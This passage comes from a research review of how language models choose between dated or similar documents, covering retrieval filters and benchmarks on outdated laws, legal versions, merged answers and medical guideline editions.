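The fit is best when the date in the question falls within a rule's period of validity, and it declines the further the date is from that period. The weight α is larger when the question states a precise date. If a document has no dates, the system uses the date it was added to the collection. The documents and questions were synthetic, so the balance between the methods could differ for real records.

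Adjusting the ranking has its own drawback, because the wrong versions can stay in the prompt. *StaleBench* (2026) tested this with the memories of AI agents, where several versions of a fact build up. Ranking by date put the current version first 92% of the time, but older versions of the same fact filled the remaining places, and the model reading the results answered correctly only 30% of the time. An operator with reliable tags should therefore probably use a strict filter, and one with poor tags may have to improve them before either method works well.

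Even correct version tags don't resolve the problem of branching, which arises because software teams often maintain several lines of a product at once, as with Python 3.8 and 3.9. If a team adds a security fix to both, "Which version introduced the fix?" has two correct answers, and "the previous version" may also be ambiguous. VersionRAG assumes a single sequence of versions, and its test data merged Python's parallel lines into one. Documents can also vary by platform, language or edition. A filter can handle this with an additional tag, but the number of comparisons needed for change records grows quickly.

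Users may also leave out the date or version, though some questions contain a clue. *Q-TIE* (2026), which describes a method for ranking documents by time, gives the example of a reference to the 23rd Winter Olympics, which software can rewrite as February 2018. "Is my toaster still under warranty?" has no such clue, so the system must ask for the purchase date or look it up.

A question can also contain more than one date. Alder's late-fee question involved an invoice date and a payment date, and only the invoice date determined which payment term applied. A program that simply extracts a date could choose the payment date. Sometimes the relevant date depends on the person. Nam and colleagues include rules under which students who enrolled before 2021 keep the old graduation requirements, so a filter set to today's date would remove the version that governs those students.

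When a system has to guess the scope of a question, wrong guesses limit what a filter can guarantee. Manoharan (2026), in *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval*, derived this limit for collections that mix subjects such as finance and nutrition. Software first guesses the subject of a question and then ranks documents from other subjects lower. If it misjudges 20% of the questions about one subject, the method cannot guarantee that less than 20% of the results for that subject will come from other subjects. For the subject where this share was highest, the method could guarantee a reduction from 63% to at most 40%. When the method can't meet the operator's target, it returns nothing. Asking the user would often be better, particularly with versions of one document, which are harder to tell apart than different subjects.

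### Giving a model every version

Neither Stuhlmann and colleagues nor Cymbler and colleagues tried giving a leading model every version of the document, clearly labeled, and letting it choose. The software study used smaller models and gave them selected chunks. The French study included leading models of the time but never gave them two versions of the same article together.

The experiment would have been feasible. An article in the main French tax code has 5.7 versions on average, and the researchers showed models at most 8,000 characters of each article. At about four characters per token, all the versions of a typical article would be roughly 12,000 tokens, and GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, can accept about a million. Seeing every complete version might also help models answer questions about when a feature arrived, because no single chunk contains the answer, but a model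 with all the versions could compare them.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on two dated versions of each of 128 invented records. Both models answered every question correctly at their high-effort setting. But the questions all concerned the later date, so a model that always preferred the newer version would also have scored 100%. The researchers also asked five smaller open models about the earlier date, using Wikipedia pages. Selecting the right version in advance raised those models' accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points compared with showing them both versions.

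## Experiments on models given several similar documents

A model can answer from the wrong document even when the governing one is in its prompt. The smaller models that did worse with two dated Wikipedia pages than with one had the right page in their prompts both times, so better search could not have helped. An early test of this kind of error used people and places that share a name.

### Two senators named Grundy

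In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave five language models a passage about each of two US senators named Grundy and asked when Senator Grundy served. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy served from December 1929 to December 1930. Llama2-7b merged the two men into one, answering that he served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

Lee and colleagues built 36,098 questions of this kind from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people, places and works with the same name. Nearly every passage answers the question correctly for somebody, so a complete reply gives each answer with the name it belongs to. They sorted the other replies into four types:

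- A *partial* reply names one Grundy and gives his dates but leaves out the other.
- An *ambiguous* reply gives one set of dates without saying which Grundy it means.
- A *merged* reply gives both sets of dates without saying whose they are.
- The last type gives no answer.

The table shows how often each model produced each type of answer when it had only the relevant passages and no worked examples. GPT-4 answered 500 of the questions and the other models answered 7,220.

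| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 27% | 32% | 15% | 21% | 5% |
| Mistral-7b | 33% | 42% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Llama2-13b | 13% | 34% | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 47% | 19% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 25% | 12% | 21% | 3% |

GPT-4 gave complete answers more than five times as often as GPT-3.5, but it merged details about different people just as often. Showing GPT-4 two examples of complete answers cut its merged replies from 21% to 13%, but the same examples did not help Llama2-7b.

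All five models are obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The categories are still useful, because few later studies count merged answers separately. The test can't measure how often a model answers from the wrong document, because none of the passages is the wrong one. The closest category is the ambiguous reply, which would mislead anyone who had the other Grundy in mind. The scoring program checks only that the names and answers appear, so it would count a reply that swapped the two men's dates as complete, although the researchers saw no such reply in 600 outputs.

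### Accounts from neighbouring years

An institution's yearly financial statements are hard to tell apart because they share a layout and most of their wording. Ben Faircloth of Seekr, a company that sells AI software, tested two models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, according to the news report *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026). With only the correct statement in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-72B answered 92.5%. When Faircloth added similar statements from other years, Llama's score fell to 85.0% and Qwen's to 87.5%.

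Those drops amount to eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, and four is too few to rule out chance. If the extra statements made no real difference and any answer that changed was equally likely to get better or worse, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Eight changes would do so only one time in 128, so the result for Llama is more convincing, though less so if some of its other answers improved. Faircloth's employer also has a commercial interest in the subject.

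Seekr used attribution, which traces the source that shaped each answer, and concluded that the models sometimes drew on the wrong year's statement, which would be a wrong-document answer. Questions answered with a single figure leave little room for merged answers, but the reported scores don't distinguish wrong-year figures from ordinary mistakes. The models missed four and six questions even when they were given only the right statement. When the system had to search all the statements itself, accuracy fell much further, mostly because it retrieved the wrong record.

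The same confusion can happen inside a single document, since accounts often print this year's figures beside last year's. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on company filings and analysed 944 answers that were confident and wrong. In 30% of them, the model found the right line but copied a figure from another period or column. An automatic checker could not catch these errors, because the model's quotation was genuine and contained the number it reported. Most of the other wrong answers had the wrong scale or unit.

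### Outdated passages and harmless clutter

*HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected about 96,000 questions from Wikipedia edits that updated a fact, such as basketball player Russell Westbrook's move from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets in the summer of 2024. It tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. Each prompt had a passage with the current answer. The researchers then added either an outdated version of that passage or a passage on a related subject that did not answer the question.

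| Model | Correct with a related passage | Correct with an outdated passage | Wrong with a related passage | Wrong with an outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 83% | 4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 68% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 56% | 4% | 22% |

In the remaining cases, the models responded that they did not know or were unsure. They had the information they needed to choose correctly, because the prompt included the current date, each passage's last edit date, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

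Related passages did little harm, even when there were several. Increasing their number from one to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by less than one percentage point. A single outdated passage did far more harm than six related ones.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time with the current passage first and 75% with it last. Qwen2.5 7B was right 42% of the time with the current passage first and 70% with it last. An operator who wanted to use ordering as a safeguard would have to test it on their own model, and again after replacing that model.

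Ouyang and colleagues put all wrong answers in one class, so their data don't separate answers that merged documents from answers taken from the wrong document. Since most of the questions seem to require a single fact, the most common error was probably giving the outdated one. Every question was also about the present, and the newest passage was always right, so the test can't show what happens when the older version governs, as it did for Alder's June invoice.

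Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, tested whether a larger number of documents in itself lowers models' scores. Each question required combining two to four Wikipedia passages, which they mixed with passages on related subjects, up to 20 in all. When they removed a distracting passage, they lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same articles to keep the prompt the same length. Most models scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, though Qwen2 hardly changed.

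When randomly chosen paragraphs replaced the related passages, the larger models now did better as the number of documents rose. So the number of documents can't be the whole problem, and their similarity seems to matter more. Liu's experiments with padding and rival values suggested the same.

Levy and colleagues' questions also required the models to combine sources. Similar passages can therefore interfere when a model needs to combine sources, as well as lead it to combine sources it shouldn't. Removing documents that don't apply should help in both cases.

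### Sentences from another attack

Security companies publish reports on how hackers broke into particular networks. Analysts then list the techniques each report describes, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) had language models do this for 31 reports, then repeated the test after mixing in sentences from reports on unrelated attacks. They measured precision, the share of the techniques a model listed that human annotators had also found, and recall, the share of the annotators' techniques that the model listed.

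| System | Precision, original | Precision, mixed | Recall, original | Recall, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.1% | 28.6% | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.5% | 27.8% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| ARBITRA | 72.2% | 65.7% | 63.5% | 55.1% |

A list that includes a technique from somebody else's attack is a merged answer. Jin and Shin's experiment is also one of the few tests of contamination on fairly recent commercial models. However, they scattered the second report's sentences through the first instead of placing the reports side by side, which gave the models little chance to notice a boundary, so the experiment doesn't quite test whether models can keep documents apart. The closest practical equivalent is a system that retrieves chunks from several contracts and removes the parties' names.

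It is also unclear how much of the lost precision came from merging. The paper describes the added sentences as "unlabeled", which probably means annotators had found no technique in them. If so, some of the new errors came from finding techniques in text that described none. About two thirds of the techniques that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 listed for the original reports did not match the reference, so the models either made this error often already or found techniques that the annotators had missed.

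Jin and Shin's own system, also called ARBITRA, has three models propose techniques and debate the ones they disagree about. They present it as more robust, and it did lose a smaller share of its precision, 9% compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 17% for GPT-5.5. But it lost slightly more in percentage points, 6.5 compared with 5.5 and 5.7. Its real advantage was that its precision was much higher to begin with, due in large part to training on other reports from the same collection.

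One of the three models accepts a technique only if it can quote an exact phrase from the report. This rule doesn't protect against text from the wrong report, which can also supply an exact phrase. When the model worked alone, its precision fell from 60.5% to 50.2%, the steepest fall of the three.

### Nine sets of treatment advice

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, divided lung cancer guidelines into nine clinical scenarios and wrote software rules that pick one for each patient. A language model then writes a treatment plan from the advice for that scenario. For example, if a surgeon has removed a small lung tumour and the laboratory has found cancer in one lymph node and a mutation in the EGFR gene, the relevant advice is for treatment after surgery. If the cancer had spread to other organs, a different part of the guidelines would apply, even with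 the same mutation.

Lu and colleagues tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B on English versions of 1,000 real cases. With only the advice for the scenario that applied, it scored 65.5 out of 100 for agreement with the treating doctors' plans. The score fell to 49.8 when the model was given the advice for all nine scenarios, and the share of its recommended drugs that matched the doctor's plan fell from 74% to 60%. The nine texts, which they call "guidelines", all concern lung cancer but cover different types of patient, so they are a good example of documents with separate scopes.

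The fall has several possible causes: the prompt was longer, the model had to work out which scenario applied, and it may have mixed advice from more than one. To help separate these causes, the researchers had a language model choose the scenario and then supplied only the advice for that scenario. The score was just 4.7 points below the full system's.

That is surprising, because language models were poor at choosing. In a related test, a model choosing from a bare list of scenarios picked the one in the doctor's plan for only 38% of patients, compared with 80% for the software rules. Poor choices alone therefore probably don't explain the 15.7-point loss. Seeing the other eight texts while writing seems to have done more harm than working from a single text that was sometimes the wrong one. An operator without reliable rules may get better results by having a model choose one document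 first and then write from that document alone than by supplying every document at once.

These results call for caution, partly because the model is small and old, and a much stronger one might lose little from seeing all nine texts. An AI judge scored the agreement, and a doctor's actual plan may depart from the guidelines for reasons the record leaves out. Lu and colleagues also did not count how many of the bad plans mixed scenarios and how many followed a single wrong one.

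### Results on the newest models

In the most encouraging result so far, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored perfectly on Oh and colleagues' questions about the later of two records. This suggests that leading models can at least read a date and act on it when the records are short and clearly labeled.

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) tested whether eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, could reach a conclusion from medical studies that disagreed. The models misunderstood the evidence in only 1.5% of the 5,376 failed answers. In 69%, they did not commit to any main conclusion. The more capable models committed more often but sometimes weighed the evidence differently from the human reviewers. That difference appeared in 29% of GPT-6.1 Terra's failures and 42% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's.

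Hedging could produce an error with governing documents, though it may be sensible when medical studies disagree. A model might report that the payment term in Alder's contract is 30 or 45 days "depending on the source", when the invoice date determines which term applies. The model would not have misread the documents, but Alder would still not know when to pay.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

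Finding a document with the same figure as a wrong answer does not always show where the answer came from. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave 41% of the federal poverty level as the income limit, as of July 2025, for parents in Oklahoma's Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. The figure matched Iowa's limit at the time, but also two earlier Oklahoma limits. A researcher who had only the current rules of other states would conclude that the model had confused two states, while one who had only Oklahoma's past rules would conclude that it had used an old version.

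Feng collected wrong Medicaid answers from nine models and compared them with current limits in other states. For 58.6% of the answers, another state's limit was the only match. That share fell to 33.1% when Feng also compared the same answers with older limits and other figures from the state in question.

Some of the fall was inevitable, because a longer list of numbers produces more accidental matches. To measure this, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the comparison. The share still fell by about 15 points. The other 10 points suggest that some answers really were connected to the right state's records, though no one can say which ones.

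Feng also gives a short proof of the limit. Suppose two documents contain the same figure and a model gives that figure. A method that looks only at the question, the answer and the documents receives the same input whichever document the model used, so it must give the same result. If it names one document, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. When *k* documents match and one is the true source, a random guess among them is right with probability 1/*k*.

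Merged answers are even harder to identify when the reply is a single figure. In the cleaning company example, the wrong answer taken from Birch's contract alone and the answer merged from both contracts had the same due date and fee. Only an account of how the assistant reached its result could distinguish them. Lee and colleagues could count merged answers because their questions required several facts and the names that went with them.

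### How models tie a fact to its source

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers a model computes internally to learn how it arrives at an answer. Some have studied *binding*, the way a model tracks which fact belongs to which person or thing in its prompt. In 2023, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used short prompts that said, for example, that Alice lives in one capital city and Bob in another. They found that the model's internal representations of Alice and her city share a tag, and those of Bob and his city share a different one. When the researchers swapped the tags, the model answered as if Alice lived in Bob's city. The tags are points in a continuous space, and the model has more trouble telling two apart when they are close together.

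Later experiments, published in 2025, found that models use more than one kind of cue. They track where a pair of items comes in a list, but this signal becomes less precise in the middle of a long list. They also look up a fact through the name attached to it.

These findings suggest how similar documents might cause errors. If a prompt has two passages about "Senator Grundy", the name doesn't help much in choosing which dates to use. Two versions of a contract are harder to tell apart, because both use the phrase "the late fee" and the only difference may be a date on the first page. To answer correctly, the model has to match the fee to its version and the version to that date. A person reading ten unlabelled pages from two similar contracts would have much the same difficulty.

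This explanation is plausible but not yet established. The binding experiments used short, artificial sentences about clearly different people. A convincing test would give a model near-identical documents, find cases where the model answers with the wrong version's figure, and check whether correcting the internal tags also corrects the answer.

Poor binding is also only a partial explanation. Ouyang and colleagues tested separately whether models recognised the current passage as current and the old one as outdated. When Llama 3.1 70B got both right, only 4% of its answers to the original questions were wrong, compared with 73% when it got both wrong. That fits the idea that models often fail to connect a passage with its date. But when the model recognised the old passage as outdated and failed only to recognise the current one as current, 36% of its answers were still wrong, so it could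 identify a passage as outdated without reliably answering accordingly.

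## Tests of whether models choose the governing text

A Chinese court hearing a dispute in 2023 over a guarantee from 2016 will normally apply the law in force in 2016, even though China replaced that law with a Civil Code in 2021. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses real cases from this period to test whether language models can work out which law governs.

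### Chinese judgments before and after the Civil Code

The test, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 civil judgments that Chinese courts issued between 2022 and 2024. Software extracted the facts and the plaintiff's claims from each judgment, and a model then had to name the provisions that apply without being given any statutes or the court's reasoning.

The correct answer is the law that the court cited. A case belongs to the old-law half of the test if the court cited a statute that the Code replaced, such as the Contract Law, and to the new-law half if it cited the Code. The researchers made the halves equal, so their sizes don't show how often old law governs in practice. Each run used 100 random cases from each half, and the results are averages over four runs.

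The score for a case is

score = correct provisions ÷ all provisions that the court or the model cited

A provision counts as correct only if the model names it in the version that the court applied. Suppose a court applied one provision of the old Contract Law and one of the old Security Law. A model that gets the second right but cites the Code in place of the first scores 1/2. If it also cites an irrelevant provision on accidents, it scores 1/3. Because models can earn partial credit, an average of 70% doesn't mean that the model got 70% of cases right.

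The last column of the table shows the old-law score after the researchers added a short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the law is retroactive.

| Model | New law governed | Old law governed | Old law governed, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 13.5% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 1.4% | 11.3% |
| LegalOne-8B | 80.0% | 9.3% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8% | 2.8% | 38.6% |
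| GLM-4.7 | 78.7% | 8.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5% | 2.0% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 9.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0% | 14.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 23.7% | 41.6% |

Without the reminder, all nine models scored above 70% when new law governed and below 25% when old law did. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors were citations of the Code where an older statute governed. The opposite mistake never exceeded 14%.

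A program that always cited the Code would score zero on the old-law half, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to zero. The high scores on the new-law half are weak evidence of legal skill, because a model could get them without checking dates.

### Why the models missed the older law

Huang and colleagues first checked whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge. In one quiz, the models classified 50 provisions as coming from the Code or from an earlier statute, and their accuracy ranged from 88% to 100%. A second quiz had 16 questions on which law applies under a stated condition, such as when the parties signed a contract before the Code took effect but performed it afterwards. Every model scored above 80%.

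The researchers conclude that missing knowledge is probably not the main cause. That seems right, but the second quiz was also easier because its prompt included an instruction to recall the rules on old and new law, while the question in the main test was only, "If you encounter the following legal case, which legal provisions should apply?" A model could take that as a question about today's law, though a careful lawyer would still notice the dates in the facts.

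More reasoning often did not help. GPT-5.4 improved from 2% with no reasoning to 24% at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 1% and 3% at every setting. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly scored 29%, while the version that reasons first scored 2%. Scores on general science and coding tests were also poor predictors of how well a model would do on old-law cases.

The reminder helped most of the reasoning models a lot, although it gave no rule for choosing a law. A longer hint, which explained that new law normally does not apply to past events and listed the exceptions, raised Qwen3-80B to 51% but Claude Opus 4.6 to only 16%. Most models that answered without reasoning gained little from either hint. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 1% to 8% with the longer one, and the direct version of Qwen3-30B got worse.

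The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, which seriously weakens the evidence for these gains. A hint that made a model cite old law every time would have appeared to work very well. Operators should check that such a hint doesn't cause errors in cases under current law before adding it to a prompt.

Huang and colleagues also examined what the hints changed while four of the models were reasoning. At each point where a model wrote the name of a law or a phrase about retroactivity, they measured its uncertainty about the next token as

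H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. H is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more options. Both hints raised the average in all four models, which fits the idea that the models stopped settling on the Code too quickly. It is only indirect evidence, since a hint may also change which phrases a model writes, and some phrases are less predictable than others.

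### What a court's citations can establish

Labels taken from court judgments have a big advantage over labels written for a test. A judge decided which law applied in a real dispute, after hearing both sides, and had no stake in how an AI system would perform.

But courts can apply the wrong version of a law, so their citations don't prove which version governed the case. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) describes a German case from October 2019, in which a court banned evening matches at a football stadium under noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier. A test that took its answer key from court judgments would have marked the superseded limits as correct. Two legally trained members of Huang's team checked about 1% of the Chinese judgments, but only to see whether the software had extracted the text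 accurately.

Some Chinese cases also have no clean division between old and new law. The Code can apply to earlier events where it better protects people's rights or fills a gap in the old law. A court may also use the Code's more detailed provisions to support its reasoning while the old law still governs. In their error analysis, Huang and colleagues counted any answer citing both versions of a law as wrong, which may have been too strict in such cases.

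None of this could plausibly explain the whole gap between the two halves. The gap is 81 points for Claude Opus 4.6, so the courts or the software would have to be wrong in most of the old-law cases to explain it. The labels are good evidence that the models usually name a different law from the one a court applied.

They are much weaker evidence that the models would have decided the cases wrongly. The Code kept much of the content of the statutes it replaced, so a model could cite the wrong law and still reach the right outcome, which TALD-Bench does not score.

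### When the wrong version changes the answer

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a Thai study, measured that effect with 1,670 test cases built from the decisions of three courts. It gave 13 open models the sections each court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale Thai bar examiners use.

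In one case, a woman died without a husband, children or surviving parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that applies the current text will probably award the money to the sister.

| What happened to the law after the decision | Cases | Average loss from reading the current text |
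|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| New wording, same rule | 331 | 0.00 |
| New rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

An amendment mattered only if it changed the rule itself, which a small change in wording could do. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed a buyer's protection. An amendment to a rule on dividing property after divorce replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" and left the answer the same.

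The losses are small compared with those in the French tax test, but Cymbler and colleagues kept almost only questions whose answer had changed for that test. The Thai cases are closer to what a lawyer would meet. For amended laws, the right text raised the share of answers that agreed with the court from 57.6% to 59.2%. It improved the reasoning more than the verdict. The 13 models were also fairly weak, and the stronger ones lost more from reading the wrong text.

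A test that checks only section numbers would have missed most of this, because the models' score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the rule had changed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, but only nine fully record the version.

The current text can also contain the old rule. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reports that German law on company size keeps its past thresholds in the current version. A model wrote programs from the current text and from the text for the right date, and the two sets of programs scored the same in the years when a threshold changed.

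### Results on newer models

Huang and colleagues also ran the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families on TALD-Bench, without hints. The best score when old law governed was 41%, from GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, but that model's score fell to 33% at the highest effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 28% and 32%, far above the 1% to 3% of Opus 4.6. Every model in every setting still did better when new law governed.

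Part of the improvement came from citing old law more often, including where it did not apply. GPT-5.6 Sol's old-law score rose 29 points between no reasoning and medium reasoning effort, while its new-law score fell from 79% to 68%.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues have tested still newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and three versions of Gemini 4, on 500 of the Thai cases. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, scoring 7.78 out of 10 when it could search the law. But software limited that search to the text in force on the date of the decision, so the models never had to choose a version.

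A condition without documents comes closer to testing whether models choose the governing text. Each model received the date of the decision and had to remember the law as it stood then. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40, which is encouraging because the law behind 71% of the full set of cases has changed or disappeared. The score doesn't prove that the model recalled the old versions, because reading the current text lowered the weaker models' scores by less than one point on average.

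### Newer law or more familiar law

The models may prefer the Civil Code because they favor whichever law they know best. The Code had been in force for years when developers trained them, and lawyers had written a great deal about it.

Besides their questions about older versions of German statutes, Prior and colleagues wrote 115 that depend on amendments from after the models' training, so the newest law is the least familiar to the models. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. An email had been enough since 1 January, but before that the tenant needed a signed letter.

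Without documents, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome for 40% of these questions, but its reasoning never received full marks. It applied the right version in only 14% of its answers and never declined to answer. When given the provisions valid on the date in the question, it reached the right outcome for 83%.

An amendment made after a model was trained can't be in its training data, so the errors here reflect missing information more than bias. Still, the models erred toward older law here and toward newer law in the Chinese test, and a simple bias toward the newest law can't explain both.

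Prior and colleagues also looked for a bias toward recent law in their other questions. They call the evidence mixed, because only web search did significantly worse on older events. This doesn't contradict the Chinese results, since an older version of the law governed all of Prior and colleagues' other questions. They were therefore comparing older events with more recent ones, not old-law cases with new-law cases.

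Models can occasionally return familiar wording even when the prompt contains a different version. In *BLT* (2023), researchers made a small change to a subsection of the United States Code and asked models to return the amended text. Claude 2.1, now long obsolete, returned the original wording 17 times in 1,000.

### Applying amendments to a statute

Consolidation requires models to combine documents, whereas the tests above required them to keep versions apart. A model performed badly in the only published test of consolidation on German law.

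In the consolidation study, Prior, Hof and their co-authors gave GPT-4.1-mini a paragraph of a statute and an act that amended it, and asked for the resulting text. A simple amendment might change a limit from €3,000 to €5,000. The 908 examples came from four major German codes. An answer counted as exact only if it matched the official text character for character, ignoring spaces.

| Code | Single amendments applied exactly | Chains of amendments applied exactly |
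|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 76% | 29% |
| Civil Code | 59% | 56% |
| Commercial Code | 53% | 27% |
| Income Tax Act | 30% | 2% |
| All four | 50% | 21% |

The chains had 2.79 amendments on average. If each step succeeded independently 50.3% of the time, about 15% of such chains would be correct, since 0.503^2.79 ≈ 0.15. Ordinary errors accumulating across steps would therefore roughly account for the fall to 21%. The second amendment may change words that the first one inserted, so an early mistake can make the next step impossible. The figures for individual codes are rough because there were only 117 chains, nine of them from the Civil Code.

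Errors in extracting text from multi-column PDFs, rather than errors by the model, caused some of the mismatches. They affected both the amendments and the texts used for comparison, especially for the Income Tax Act. A legal expert reviewed 100 inexact results and judged that 27 had cosmetic or minimal effects, 36 materially changed a section, and 12 made a major change or affected someone's rights. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of all single amendments produced a text with a materially different meaning.

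Standard similarity measures did not show this problem, because the output scored 93% to 99% similar to the official text. Most of a paragraph stays the same after an amendment, so a model that failed to change €3,000 to €5,000 would still score highly.

GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025. A leading model would probably do better today, but the researchers did not test one. Some older methods rewrite the text without a language model. Prior and colleagues cite a Japanese system from 2008 that used 16 fixed text patterns and reached 99.47% accuracy, working from clean, structured files. A similar Greek system, which had to read PDFs, reached 37%, or 59% after manual corrections.

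*Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023) describes software that translates each amending act into a small program and then runs it on the statute. A person can inspect the program before it runs, and the program cannot alter a sentence it doesn't mention. Where an official consolidated text exists, an operator should use it instead of asking a model to produce one.

### Successive editions of medical guidance

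*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of clinical guidelines in which the same organisation had changed its advice on the same subject. A language model turned the differences into 721 multiple-choice questions, each offering the current advice, the outdated advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The tested models answered from memory.

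GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time. The researchers then changed the year in the question so that the older guideline gave the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model, so a model that had scored 70% would now score between 18% and 38%.

Accuracy was also lower for newer guidelines, and it declined gradually instead of dropping at the point where the models' training ended. That fits the familiarity explanation, since doctors cite an established guideline for years, while a new one has had little time to spread. The effect of giving models search tools ranged from a 3% loss to a 14% gain.

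Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, supplied the guidance itself. The team, at Google, worked with the publisher BMJ to compare editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. They generated 630 patient cases from 140 topics that had changed since December 2025. Another 731 cases had different correct answers under the American and international editions. Seven Gemini models, the newest being Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote a plan for each patient. The table shows the average share of plans that fully followed the right edition.

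| What the model received | Recently changed advice | American edition governs | International edition governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's case alone | 71% | 69% | 58% |
| The case and web search results | 76% | 69% | 62% |
| The case and the right edition | 86% | 82% | 77% |

Every model did worse when given the outdated edition, or the edition for the other region, than when given no guidance. A hospital that leaves an old edition in its system could therefore get worse advice than one whose model has no documents.

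Without guidance, the models sometimes used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, in international cases while applying diagnostic criteria more typical of the United States. These answers come close to merging sources, and the British terms could make the mismatch harder for a doctor to notice.

Models still made mistakes with the right edition, partly because one document covers many kinds of patient. In a separate set of 3,200 cases, models did better with a relevant extract than with the whole document, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96% with the extract. Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the answers. The grader agreed exactly with physicians on 178 of 200 plans, but the researchers did not repeat that check on the cases about changed or regional advice. They also never gave a model both editions at once, so the experiment measures how closely models follow the edition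 they receive, not whether they can choose between two.

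## Training experiments on keeping documents apart

A Chinese couple wrote a will in 2001 that divided three rooms among their children. In 2002 they reassigned one room in a notarised will, and in 2004 they reassigned another in an audio recording. Both died that year. Under the Inheritance Law then in force, a recording could not override a notarised will, but under the Civil Code of 2021 the latest will prevails whatever its form.

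*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate what the researchers' search agent, LegalSearch-R1, had learned. The agent found on the web that the rule had changed, searched a statute database with the year 2004 in its query, and correctly chose the notarised will. The researchers say the database's date filter kept the Civil Code out of the results, but the transcript they print includes the Civil Code's article beside the old law. If the transcript is right, the agent had both texts in its prompt and picked the governing one.

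### Rewarding the right answer for the right year

LegalSearch-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It can search the web, open pages, and search all past versions of 16 Chinese statutes. As in the German study, a date filter limits the statute search to versions valid on the date in the query.

The training set has 3,584 questions, 512 for each of seven tasks. The tasks include predicting a criminal charge and reciting an article as it stood in a given month. A year appears in 2,104 of the questions. For the recitation task, law students picked provisions that had changed significantly across 13 amendment versions between 2000 and 2025.

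The agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. It made eight attempts at each question, and each attempt earned 0 or 1. Bad formatting or a missing plan earned 0. Otherwise, the reward depended only on the final answer. The training software then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

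If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of +1.7 and the others get −0.6. Fan and colleagues also gave extra weight to tokens the model was unsure about, because they expected it to be unsure when deciding whether to put a date in a search.

The reward formula has no term for dates, so the agent had to learn that dated searches produce more correct answers. It seems to have done so, since the number of dated searches rose from about 100 to more than 250 during training. The table compares the agent's scores out of 100 with those of three other systems.

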